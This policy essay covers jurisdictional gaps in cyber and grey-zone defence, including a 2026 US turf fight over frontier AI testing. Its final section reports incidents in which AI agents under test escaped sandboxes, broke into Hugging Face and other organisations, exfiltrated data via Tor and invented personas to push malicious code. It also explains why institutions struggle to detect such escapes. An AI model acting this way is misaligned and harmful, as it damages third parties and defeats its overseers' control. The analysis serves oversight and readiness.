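According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a single attack on a utility can require several reports with different deadlines and definitions, while the staff filing them may also be trying to restore service.

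The last row comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. The bill led to an open turf dispute. The Justice Department wanted companies to report to the FBI as well, and Monaco, by then deputy attorney general, said the bill left the FBI "on the sidelines". Easterly supported the bill and promised to share reports immediately. The FBI had a practical argument, because a delay of hours can let criminals move a ransom out of reach, but it also stood to lose its place as the first agency companies called. Congress kept CISA as the recipient and required it to pass reports to other agencies within 24 hours.

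More than four years later, the rule has not taken effect. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA proposed it in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still pending in November. Many companies wanted a narrower rule that fitted better with existing ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into this (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, Federal News Network, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, most private companies can choose whether to report incidents to CISA.

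### A sharing law on short extensions

Voluntary sharing depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. Congress let the law lapse from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It is due to expire again on December 11.

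The House included a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in its defence bill, but the Senate did not, and Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Paul wants any renewal to limit officials' contacts with social media companies, because he thinks the agency CISA suppressed lawful speech under President Biden. The current administration shares his criticism of the agency's past work but still wants a simple extension.

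The lapses seem to have done less harm than the companies feared. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of firms that exchange threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). His members already had sharing agreements and were used to sharing, so they were the least likely to stop during a six-week gap.

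### CISA's lost staff

Daniel had noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to budget and staff cuts. The agency has lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump returned to office (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026). By September 2026 it was preparing to hire about 250 people (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026), about a quarter of the number it had lost. Yet the White House budget for 2027 proposed eliminating almost 900 more positions. CISA has also taken on new work, including a share in the classified testing of AI models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubts that the agency has enough people to do it.

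Nobody has published a measure of how the cuts affected CISA's response to intrusions. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to find out. Industry leaders and local officials have told a senator that the agency is less responsive, which is plausible but hard to check. A weaker CISA could also shift the balance that Directive 41 tried to strike, because a victim who can reach only the FBI will get responders who know more about catching intruders than about repairing networks.

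### Britain's single centre

Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in October 2016, three months after Obama signed Directive 41. The government formed the centre by merging several bodies that had given companies and government departments overlapping advice, and made it part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ can therefore share what it learns abroad with the people who help British victims without going through another agency. In the United States, the NSA might have to pass the same information to CISA.

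The National Crime Agency, rather than the centre, leads investigations of serious cybercrime, and companies must still report many losses of personal data to a separate regulator. GCHQ also faces an internal conflict when it finds a flaw in widely used software, because its spies may want to exploit the flaw while its defenders want the maker to fix it. GCHQ says it normally discloses such flaws, but outsiders cannot check how often it makes an exception.

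The WannaCry attack of May 2017 tested the new arrangement. Malicious software locked computers across the National Health Service and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. Although there was now a single national centre, government auditors found that local hospitals had reported the attack to several bodies, including the police, and that it was not immediately clear who should lead. The health service had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack.

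It is hard to say whether the British model produces better security, because Britain is smaller and has fewer large telephone companies, and neither country publishes figures that would allow a fair comparison of how quickly it detects and removes intruders. Placing the defenders inside a spy agency might also be unpopular in the United States, where the NSA's domestic role has been controversial since Snowden's disclosures. But Britain gives victims one main source of technical help while keeping its police and regulators separate. The United States could do the same without letting the NSA search domestic servers, though it would need to decide which agency victims should contact and give that agency enough staff to help them.

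## Adversaries who operate where one agency's authority ends

The SolarWinds hackers may have rented American servers to avoid NSA surveillance, or they may have known only that traffic from an American server attracts less attention. The difference affects the remedy, because closing a gap between agencies' authority should remove the benefit for an opponent who exploited it unknowingly, but one who sought it out will probably look for another.

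### A test for intent

Doctrine, captured documents, testimony and changes in behaviour can each suggest that an opponent chose a method because it falls between agencies' responsibilities. Doctrine shows that an organisation has thought about exploiting such gaps, but not that it did so in a particular case. A captured order can show that it did, if the order gives the reason for the method. Planners can also testify to their reasons, though they may boast or lie. Often the only evidence available is behaviour. If responsibility for an area passes from the police to the navy and the opponent soon changes his method, with nothing else having changed, he was probably tracking which agency was in charge.

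Finding after an attack that the target lay on a seam, where one agency's authority ends and another's begins, is not enough to show that the attacker chose it for that reason, because seams are common. If, to use invented numbers, 30% of possible targets lie on seams and an attacker ignores seams when choosing, there is still an 83% chance that at least one of five attacks will hit one.

### Chinese coast guard and militia ships

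China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters off the Philippines, as well as islands that Japan controls. It presses these claims mainly with coast guard ships and a maritime militia of fishing crews whom the armed forces organise and train. If a government responds with police vessels, they may be outnumbered, but sending warships against fishing boats can make it look like the aggressor.

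The Philippines faced this choice in April 2012, when its navy found Chinese boats fishing at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from its main island. Two Chinese civilian patrol ships moved in to prevent arrests. Within days, Manila replaced its warship with a coast guard vessel to avoid militarising the dispute. In June it withdrew its ships, believing China had agreed to do the same, but China kept control of the shoal.

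The Philippines' 1951 defence treaty with the United States applies to an "armed attack", and it was long unclear whether ramming a coast guard ship could count as one. In 2019 the United States said the treaty covered public vessels in the South China Sea, and guidelines issued in May 2023 named the coast guard. In June 2024, Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes stopped Philippine navy boats at a reef, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. A senior Philippine official said the incident was probably a misunderstanding or an accident. Three days later the country's defence secretary called it a deliberate use of force, but neither the Philippines nor the United States treated it as an armed attack.

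Japanese law forbids the coast guard to act as a military force. If the coast guard cannot handle a situation, the navy can join a "maritime security operation", but the prime minister must approve it and the sailors then work largely under police rules for using weapons. In 2015 the cabinet agreed that ministers could approve such operations by telephone. Japan also built up a dedicated fleet for the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, so that the coast guard could handle more incidents without the navy.

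There is some direct evidence that China intends to exploit this division. In a 2013 television interview, Zhang Zhaozhong, a Chinese officer and military commentator, described wrapping a disputed reef in layers like a cabbage, with fishing boats on the inside and warships on the outside. China has reduced the same division on its own side by placing its coast guard, since 2018, under the Central Military Commission, which also commands the navy.

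But Zhang was a commentator, and most countries, including Japan, send coast guards to disputed waters because they are less likely than navies to start a war. China's behaviour does not settle the question either. Japan said in 2016 that it would use its navy if foreign warships entered the territorial waters around the Senkakus. Chinese coast guard ships regularly enter those waters. Chinese warships have generally stayed out, but they had done so before the announcement too.

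### Crimea's first days

On February 27, 2014, five days after Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych lost power, about 50 Russian special forces soldiers posing as a local militia seized the Crimean parliament. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017), a study for the US Army, reports that local police visibly helped them get in. Russian paratroopers later wore police uniforms to keep order.

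Ukraine's police and security service would have been responsible for dealing with armed locals who seized a building, while its army would have been responsible for dealing with foreign soldiers. Russia's lease on a naval base in Crimea made this division of responsibility even less clear, because it allowed Russia to bring in more troops. One landing ship with 300 soldiers followed normal border procedures, although Russia had not given the required advance notice.

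The abridged record of Ukraine's February 28 security council meeting in Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* shows that officials already knew the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were Russian. The usual account is nevertheless that the missing insignia gave Russia time. War on the Rocks argues that Moscow's denials created enough confusion for Russian forces to consolidate control, and that these forces had confined Ukrainian troops to their bases before orders came from Kyiv.

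Ukraine's leaders disagreed about what to call the operation in Crimea. The acting prosecutor general at first saw only an illegal appointment of local officials. Oleksandr Turchynov, the acting president, called it separatism and terrorism. The prosecutor then said it could legally count as a military attack and justify martial law. A deputy prime minister objected that martial law would be useless in Crimea because the government no longer had a working police force or security service there. Turchynov put martial law to a vote, and only he voted for it.

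Most of the arguments for restraint were about Ukraine's weakness. The acting defence minister had 15,000 troops in Crimea but thought that at most 2,000 would obey an order to shoot. He could gather only about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers from the whole country, while Russia had 38,000 on the border. American and German officials advised against any active steps. Yulia Tymoshenko, who led the largest party in the governing coalition, said that "no tank should leave the barracks". The council ordered the armed forces to combat readiness the next day, according to Kyiv Post's *Turchynov enforces National Security and Defense Council resolution on alerting Ukraine's Armed Forces*. About a week into the operation, Kyiv had lost effective command of its units in Crimea.

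The disguise therefore probably gave Russia little extra time, because Ukraine was too weak to respond quickly anyway. Kofman and colleagues think the disguise mattered more, because Kyiv could not tell what Russia ultimately wanted and held back for fear of escalation. The council may also have overestimated the Russian force. The defence minister reported more than 20,000 Russian combat troops in Crimea, while Kofman and colleagues describe the late-February force as one incomplete naval infantry brigade and several hundred special forces soldiers.

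RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors* notes that President Putin eventually admitted the men were Russian troops. His admission does not explain why they hid their identity. The disguise also gave Moscow a way to back out if the operation failed, which would be reason enough to use it even if Moscow never meant to divide Ukraine's police from its army.

When fighting began in eastern Ukraine in April 2014, the government called its response an "anti-terrorist operation". This allowed it to use soldiers without declaring martial law, but formally put the security service in charge of a war. Ukraine did not transfer command to the military until 2018.

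### Drones and sabotage in Europe

In the autumn of 2025, drone sightings repeatedly closed European airports, including Copenhagen's and Munich's. German law divided the response according to where a drone was and who had sent it:

| Situation | Who could act in Germany in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Most places | State police |
| Airports and railways | Federal police |
| Over or near a military site | Armed forces, whoever had sent the drone |
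| A drone that beyond doubt came from a foreign state | Arguably the armed forces, as national defence |

The last row was the hardest to apply because, while a drone is in the air, officials seldom know who sent it. *Abwehr von Drohnen durch die Bundeswehr im Inland* (2025), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes a common complaint that the police lacked the equipment to stop drones and the army lacked the legal authority. Thiel and Probst's *Kompetenzrechtliche Fragen der Schaffung von Befugnisnormen zur Verteidigung gegen Drohnen* (2025) adds that a drone can cross several states' territory in one flight.

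On February 26, 2026, the German parliament voted to let the armed forces jam or shoot down drones when civilian authorities ask for help, Reuters reported. The defence ministry can now approve a request without consulting the interior ministry, and can delegate the decision, according to Drones Magazin's *Federal government adopts measures to secure airspace*. The government also set up a joint drone defence centre for federal and state authorities.

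The most serious known incident came in early August 2026, when a drone carrying military explosives hit the wing of a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport and failed to explode. *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern* (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the opposition Greens, reports that DNA on the drone matched traces from a 2024 arson attack on the freight company DHL, which the authorities had attributed to Russia. The Greens argue that the new laws did not settle who is responsible for defending against drones, and they want to give the job to the federal police.

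The Leipzig airport case is weak evidence for that argument. The federal police were already responsible at airports, and the airport's sensors had missed the drone, so nobody was waiting for permission to act. Investigators also found antennas, presumably for steering the drone, on a tree in an abandoned village just outside the airport. The state police would normally be responsible there, but an empty village next to the runway is a good hiding place regardless of which police force covers it.

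Germans still disagree about the remedy. In *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?* (Volmer, 2026), an expert says the police would be overwhelmed once they faced drones steered through fibre-optic cable, if not before. Such drones don't depend on a radio link that the police could jam. *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026) reports that the federal and state governments were discussing further powers by September. In *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, Groh (2026) considers the existing division of duties sound, provided that the police and the army practise together.

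A court case exposed a clearer gap in legal authority at sea. In December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across a power cable and several data cables between Finland and Estonia. Finnish police and border guards boarded it within a day, after it moved into Finnish waters. But in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three of its officers because the damage happened outside those waters and jurisdiction belonged to the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries. Prosecutors appealed. The officers denied acting deliberately, and nobody has publicly shown that they chose the location for its legal status.

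For drones, too, the evidence of intent is thin. The Insider reported that one of the flights that disrupted German airspace in October 2025 was a Frankfurt resident testing his own drone. In its official reasons for the 2026 law, the government said only that it could not rule out foreign involvement, according to the left-wing daily junge Welt. The 64% rise in reports of flying objects at German airports in the first half of 2026 does not help with the behavioural test, because the new powers took effect partway through that period, the same police remained responsible for airports, and people who have read about drones are more likely to report one.

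### Lasers over Texas

The United States had a similar dispute in February 2026, although the two main incidents may have involved no adversary. Border agents near El Paso fired an anti-drone laser, on loan from the Pentagon, without coordinating with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian airspace. The FAA closed the airspace over the city for what was meant to be ten days, but reopened it within hours. Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* that airlines cancelled 14 flights, some medical flights had to divert, and the mayor heard about the closure only after the public alert.

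The transportation secretary said the government had stopped an incursion by drug cartel drones, but the target turned out to be foil balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). About two weeks later, soldiers shot down a drone belonging to the border agency, which had launched it without telling the military task force at the border.

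The authority to fire at drones and the responsibility for keeping airliners safe belonged to different agencies. The military must notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in American airspace, but *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers accused the administration of sidestepping a bill to improve communication between the departments. In March officials from several agencies tested a laser on an old airliner fuselage and checked that it shut off when it detected civilian aircraft. In April the FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement.

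The cartels benefited if the dispute kept the lasers switched off, but they were already flying drones across the border almost every day, and there is no sign that they planned around the FAA. By September the Army credited the laser with destroying 11 aircraft and cutting drone activity by 75% (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). Even if the 75% figure is right, it mostly shows that smugglers respond to a working weapon, which they could do without knowing what each agency had agreed to.

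### Thresholds, ambiguity and speed

An opponent can most easily exploit a division of responsibility when three conditions hold. First, each act is too small to bring in the stronger responder, as with ramming that falls short of an armed attack. Second, officials cannot identify the type of event, which determines who may act. Third, the act is over before officials finish consulting each other.

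Consultation can be much too slow. A drone launched two kilometres away and flying at 20 metres a second arrives in 100 seconds. If the police need two minutes to identify it, two to ask the army for help and two to get an answer, the answer comes more than four minutes after the drone. The German procedure of 2026 is therefore better suited to drones that hover for an hour or return every night than to an attack like the one at Leipzig.

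The obvious remedy, letting the people on the spot act without asking, can lead to mistakes. In Texas, agents and soldiers who fired without enough consultation aimed at balloons and shot down a friendly drone. Giving them a shared picture of what is in the air would reduce such mistakes without adding phone calls.

Agencies do not always need to consult quickly. The standoff at Scarborough Shoal lasted about two months, and faster consultation in Manila would not have given the Philippines more coast guard ships.

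### The sceptics' case

"Hybrid warfare" usually means combining regular troops with irregular fighters, terrorism or crime, and "grey zone" means coercion that stops short of open war. Sceptics object that both terms make separate, often improvised acts look like one design. Mark Galeotti, a historian of Russian security, coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" after a 2013 article by Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov. He apologised for the phrase in 2018 because readers had taken it for a Russian plan of war. Galeotti thinks Gerasimov was mainly describing what he believed the West was doing.

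Kofman and colleagues reject the hybrid label for Russia's seizure of Crimea, which they regard as a fairly traditional covert operation to prepare for a conventional invasion. They also doubt that Moscow decided on annexation far in advance, since the Crimean parliament moved its referendum from May 25 to March 30 and then to March 16. In eastern Ukraine they found a series of improvisations. The analyst W. Richter made a similar objection about the air incidents of 2025 in an interview with Das Blättchen that year. He thought it implausible that Russia wanted to provoke another conflict while its army was tied down in Ukraine.

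These objections are strong against the idea of a master plan, but weaker against the claim that a particular commander knew which gap in authority he was exploiting. An opponent can improvise his aims and still choose his methods carefully, as Russia did when it dressed paratroopers as police. China's case is the most convincing example of deliberate choice, because officers have discussed the method publicly and its ships have used it for more than a decade. In the European drone cases, governments have better evidence of hostile acts than of any intent to exploit the limits of police authority. They still have good reason to settle who may shoot drones down, since a hobbyist's drone can also hit an airliner.

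## The 2026 dispute over which US agency oversees frontier AI

In 2026 several parts of the American government competed for the job of testing frontier AI models, the most capable ones, before companies released them. Congress had not given any agency this job, so the president could assign it by order and change his mind later. Much of what the public knows about the contest comes from anonymous officials, some of whom probably favored one side.

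### The contenders

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its main asset was a set of voluntary agreements under which AI developers let its staff test models before release. But it had only about 30 employees and an annual budget of less than $15 million, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’* (summer 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget at $10 million, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent.

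The NSA could use its secret intelligence on foreign hackers to compare their skills with a model's. Its AI Security Center already worked with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon's career guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, has only a few dozen staff but is close to the president. The Treasury is responsible for protecting the financial sector, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, took a strong interest in AI that spring. CISA knew the hospitals and power companies that an AI-assisted hacker might attack, but it had lost about a third of its staff.

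### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks the same day. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies should evaluate such models before release.

CAISI announced on May 5 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within days the announcement disappeared from the government's website, for reasons that are not certain. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign. CAISI's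 staff were not told why they had to take it down, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

That month one person called the argument between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. The Next Web reported that the cyber director's office had proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

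On May 21 Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web reports that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. That report is hard to reconcile with the claim that CAISI's announcement conflicted with the order, unless officials were working on several drafts.

Agency rivalry may not have caused this delay. Trump's stated reason concerned regulation itself rather than which agency should be in charge of it. David Sacks, an outside adviser who had been the White House's AI czar, also reportedly intervened to delay the order. Officials who wanted no new oversight were in effect a third side in the dispute.

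### The June order and memorandum

On June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

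| Body | Role in the June order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered; it also helps design the test and the voluntary framework |
| Treasury | Helps design both, and leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws |
| CISA | Helps design both, and directs civilian agencies to strengthen their defences |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on most of this work |
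| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the design of the test and the framework |

Commerce's role was even smaller than the table suggests. The order lists the officials whom the NSA director must consult before deciding that a model is covered, and none of them is from Commerce. The order also does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had the agreements with the companies.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, went to 15 senior officials but not to the commerce secretary. It directed the defence and energy secretaries, the intelligence director and the NSA to form partnerships with AI companies to protect the companies' technology from theft. It also directed the NSA, the defence secretary and the intelligence director to propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Agencies were to coordinate their dealings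 with companies "when practicable".

### How Commerce regained a role

Commerce soon became important again, partly because it could use export controls, a legal power that the order did not mention. In June it used them against Anthropic. Gold reports that the company had to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, the version for general use, because officials feared that people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic called the action overblown. The two sides later settled, and the models returned. But the Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, and CAISI is a separate part of Commerce, so the action did not directly strengthen CAISI.

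CAISI was meanwhile losing influence. That month the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Gold's sources said the White House had also barred CAISI from meetings with other agencies. Two of its directors had left since April. The first lost the job within days and the second resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run CAISI as well.

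The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor. Officials then told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that other developers would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still secret on September 10.

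Unnamed sources in Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) said that by October Commerce was managing the reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No published order describes this change, which may have been partly nominal. A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would report to the White House science and cyber directors. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A Commerce official said that the commerce secretary had himself invited the two directors six months earlier to help manage the centre. If both accounts are right, Commerce continued to manage the reviews but lost some control over the people who ran them.

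By then the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money and attention.

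### The task force

In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The other three leaders were Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The group has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it depends on the president's support when a department disagrees with it.

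None of the four runs any of the five bodies that had been competing, although Clayton oversees the NSA's intelligence work and Michael belongs to the department that contains it. The task force also included people on both sides of the dispute over regulation. Curi describes Michael as wary of new rules, whereas Bessent and the White House chief of staff had quietly encouraged some oversight. The group had 120 days to do its work, until about the start of February 2027.

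Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Experts later warned that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may have contributed privately, but a water company looking for advice on AI would not have known.

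On November 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would also run the cyber director's office until the Senate confirmed a new head. One official would then lead the intelligence community, the task force and one of the original contenders. This should make some disagreements easier to settle, but fewer people will be able to object to an intelligence agency's view, and Clayton will have less time for each job.

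In December the task force agreed on deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The agreement does not settle which agency should test the companies' models.

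### Who should lead?

Commerce officials argued that companies would be less willing to volunteer their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Much of the industry also preferred CAISI, and OpenAI said so publicly. Companies' willingness matters in a voluntary system because testers can find dangers only in the models that companies submit.

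Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilian centre would find 60% of the dangerous abilities in the models it tests, and that developers would submit 95% of their models to it. The centre would then find 57% of all dangerous abilities. If the NSA would find 80% but developers submitted only 65% of their models, the NSA would find 52%. It would do better than the centre only if developers submitted more than about 71%. Nobody has published real figures for either agency. The largest developers might also cooperate with any agency that could block their exports.

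The NSA's strongest claim is its secret knowledge, because a civilian tester may not recognise that a model has rediscovered a technique that only a few governments possess. But the NSA, like Britain's GCHQ, may want to keep some of the flaws a model finds for its own use. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. A company might also find it hard to challenge the result because the test is classified.

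The case for the NSA is also mostly about hacking. If biological weapons become the next concern, the Energy Department's national laboratories would have a better claim to lead. Horizon similarly argues that the leading agencies could change quickly.

Kupor suggested that the task force might recommend splitting AI regulation among several agencies. One argument for this is that agencies already know their own fields, as bank regulators know banks and CISA knows power grids. However, the same model can write malicious code, advise on pathogens and move money, so its developer might face several reviews while a danger outside every agency's field got none. Dividing the work by task instead would avoid some of these problems. CAISI could hold the agreements and deal with the companies, the NSA and the laboratories could run the classified tests, and one named official could decide how to act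 on the results. CAISI and the NSA already cooperate, so neither would have to start from nothing.

### What the dispute cost and what it may have gained

The only delay with firm dates is the twelve days between the cancelled ceremony and the order, and opposition to regulation probably explains much of it. A faster order might not have prevented the summer's best-known incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and hacked another organisation. This happened during the company's own testing, whereas the order's reviews were meant for models nearing release.

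CAISI lost two directors, and some of the cyber director's AI specialists left around June, but no public evidence shows that the dispute caused these departures. Outsiders also lost the centre's published evaluations, which could have helped them judge the models for themselves.

Companies had good reason to be confused about whom to contact. In June Anthropic was dealing with Commerce over export controls. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that around the same time OpenAI limited the release of a model at the White House's request, after consulting the science and cyber offices. The June order did not help much, because it invited developers to "engage the Federal Government" without naming an office. Two months later, people at AI companies told Gold they still did not know exactly which models the government would review.

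The dispute may also have stopped a weak proposal. The June order did not create the evaluation centre that the cyber director's office had wanted under the intelligence director. The intelligence director's office would have been a poor place for a new technical centre, because its acting head was cutting staff that same month. Commerce's objections may have helped defeat the plan, but this is not publicly documented.

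The dispute also drew attention to how small CAISI was. Senator Ted Budd wrote in support of its research in June, and a congressman asked in August why it had no permanent director. According to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026), in October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds called for federal safety standards and independent testing. The summer's hacking incidents probably did more to prompt the later requests than the agencies' quarrel did. A congressional hearing in May could have tested the same proposals in public, with officials defending them under their own names.

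## How an AI could exploit gaps between institutions, and how ready governments are

In 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of real outside organisations. Nobody had intended this, so the cases are early evidence of how institutions cope with a misaligned AI, one that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The testers did not fully lose control, because they could stop the models once they knew what was happening.

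### The intrusions of 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages, and found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into the company's servers, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test.

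According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the package server to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken it over. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

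Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On July 20 the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Like the two services in the invented case of Halden Marine, each had held part of the evidence for days. There is no sign that either company was withholding it.

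OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs, where it found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April. An outside firm had built the tests, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

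The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting files for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar problem on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs had taken actions outside the scope of the test, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the activity had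 begun.

AISI's case reached other parts of government fastest. Officials briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names Hugging Face, a software supplier and outside experts, but no public authority. Anthropic names none in its July announcement either, though both companies may have told officials privately.

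By September 30, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, and its models had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

### Gaps that help an AI by accident

An AI can benefit from a gap between institutions without knowing it exists, as two of the September 11 hijackers did when the CIA did not tell the FBI about them.

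The simplest example is warning signs scattered across organisations. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI is behind some unusual activity, and five organisations each hold one sign that is four times as likely to appear if such an AI is responsible. Each organisation should raise its estimate only to about 0.4%, which would hardly justify urgently alerting a minister. Someone who saw all five signs, and knew they were independent, should put the chance at about 51%. In July the evidence was split among OpenAI, Hugging Face, a customer's program on a cloud service where agents ran code, and an outside storage account where they left files.

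Pooling warning signs between institutions would not be enough if nobody could identify them. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the second stage found only the four incidents the company already knew about.

Developers also hold much of the best evidence, including records of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. Before September 11, the government already had the missing facts in its own files. A company has reasons to share its records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but also reasons to delay, since disclosure can bring lawsuits. Its employees may also face risks. According to Duball, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three reported having been the company's contact for the outside review of the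 Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

Borders slow investigations further. In AISI's case, a British agency was testing American companies' models, which acted on an American website used by programmers worldwide. An AI can use servers in several countries within minutes, while investigators may need a foreign government's help to examine each one. That help can be slow to arrive, as when Tunisia's request for one fugitive sat in a Brussels cupboard for 13 months.

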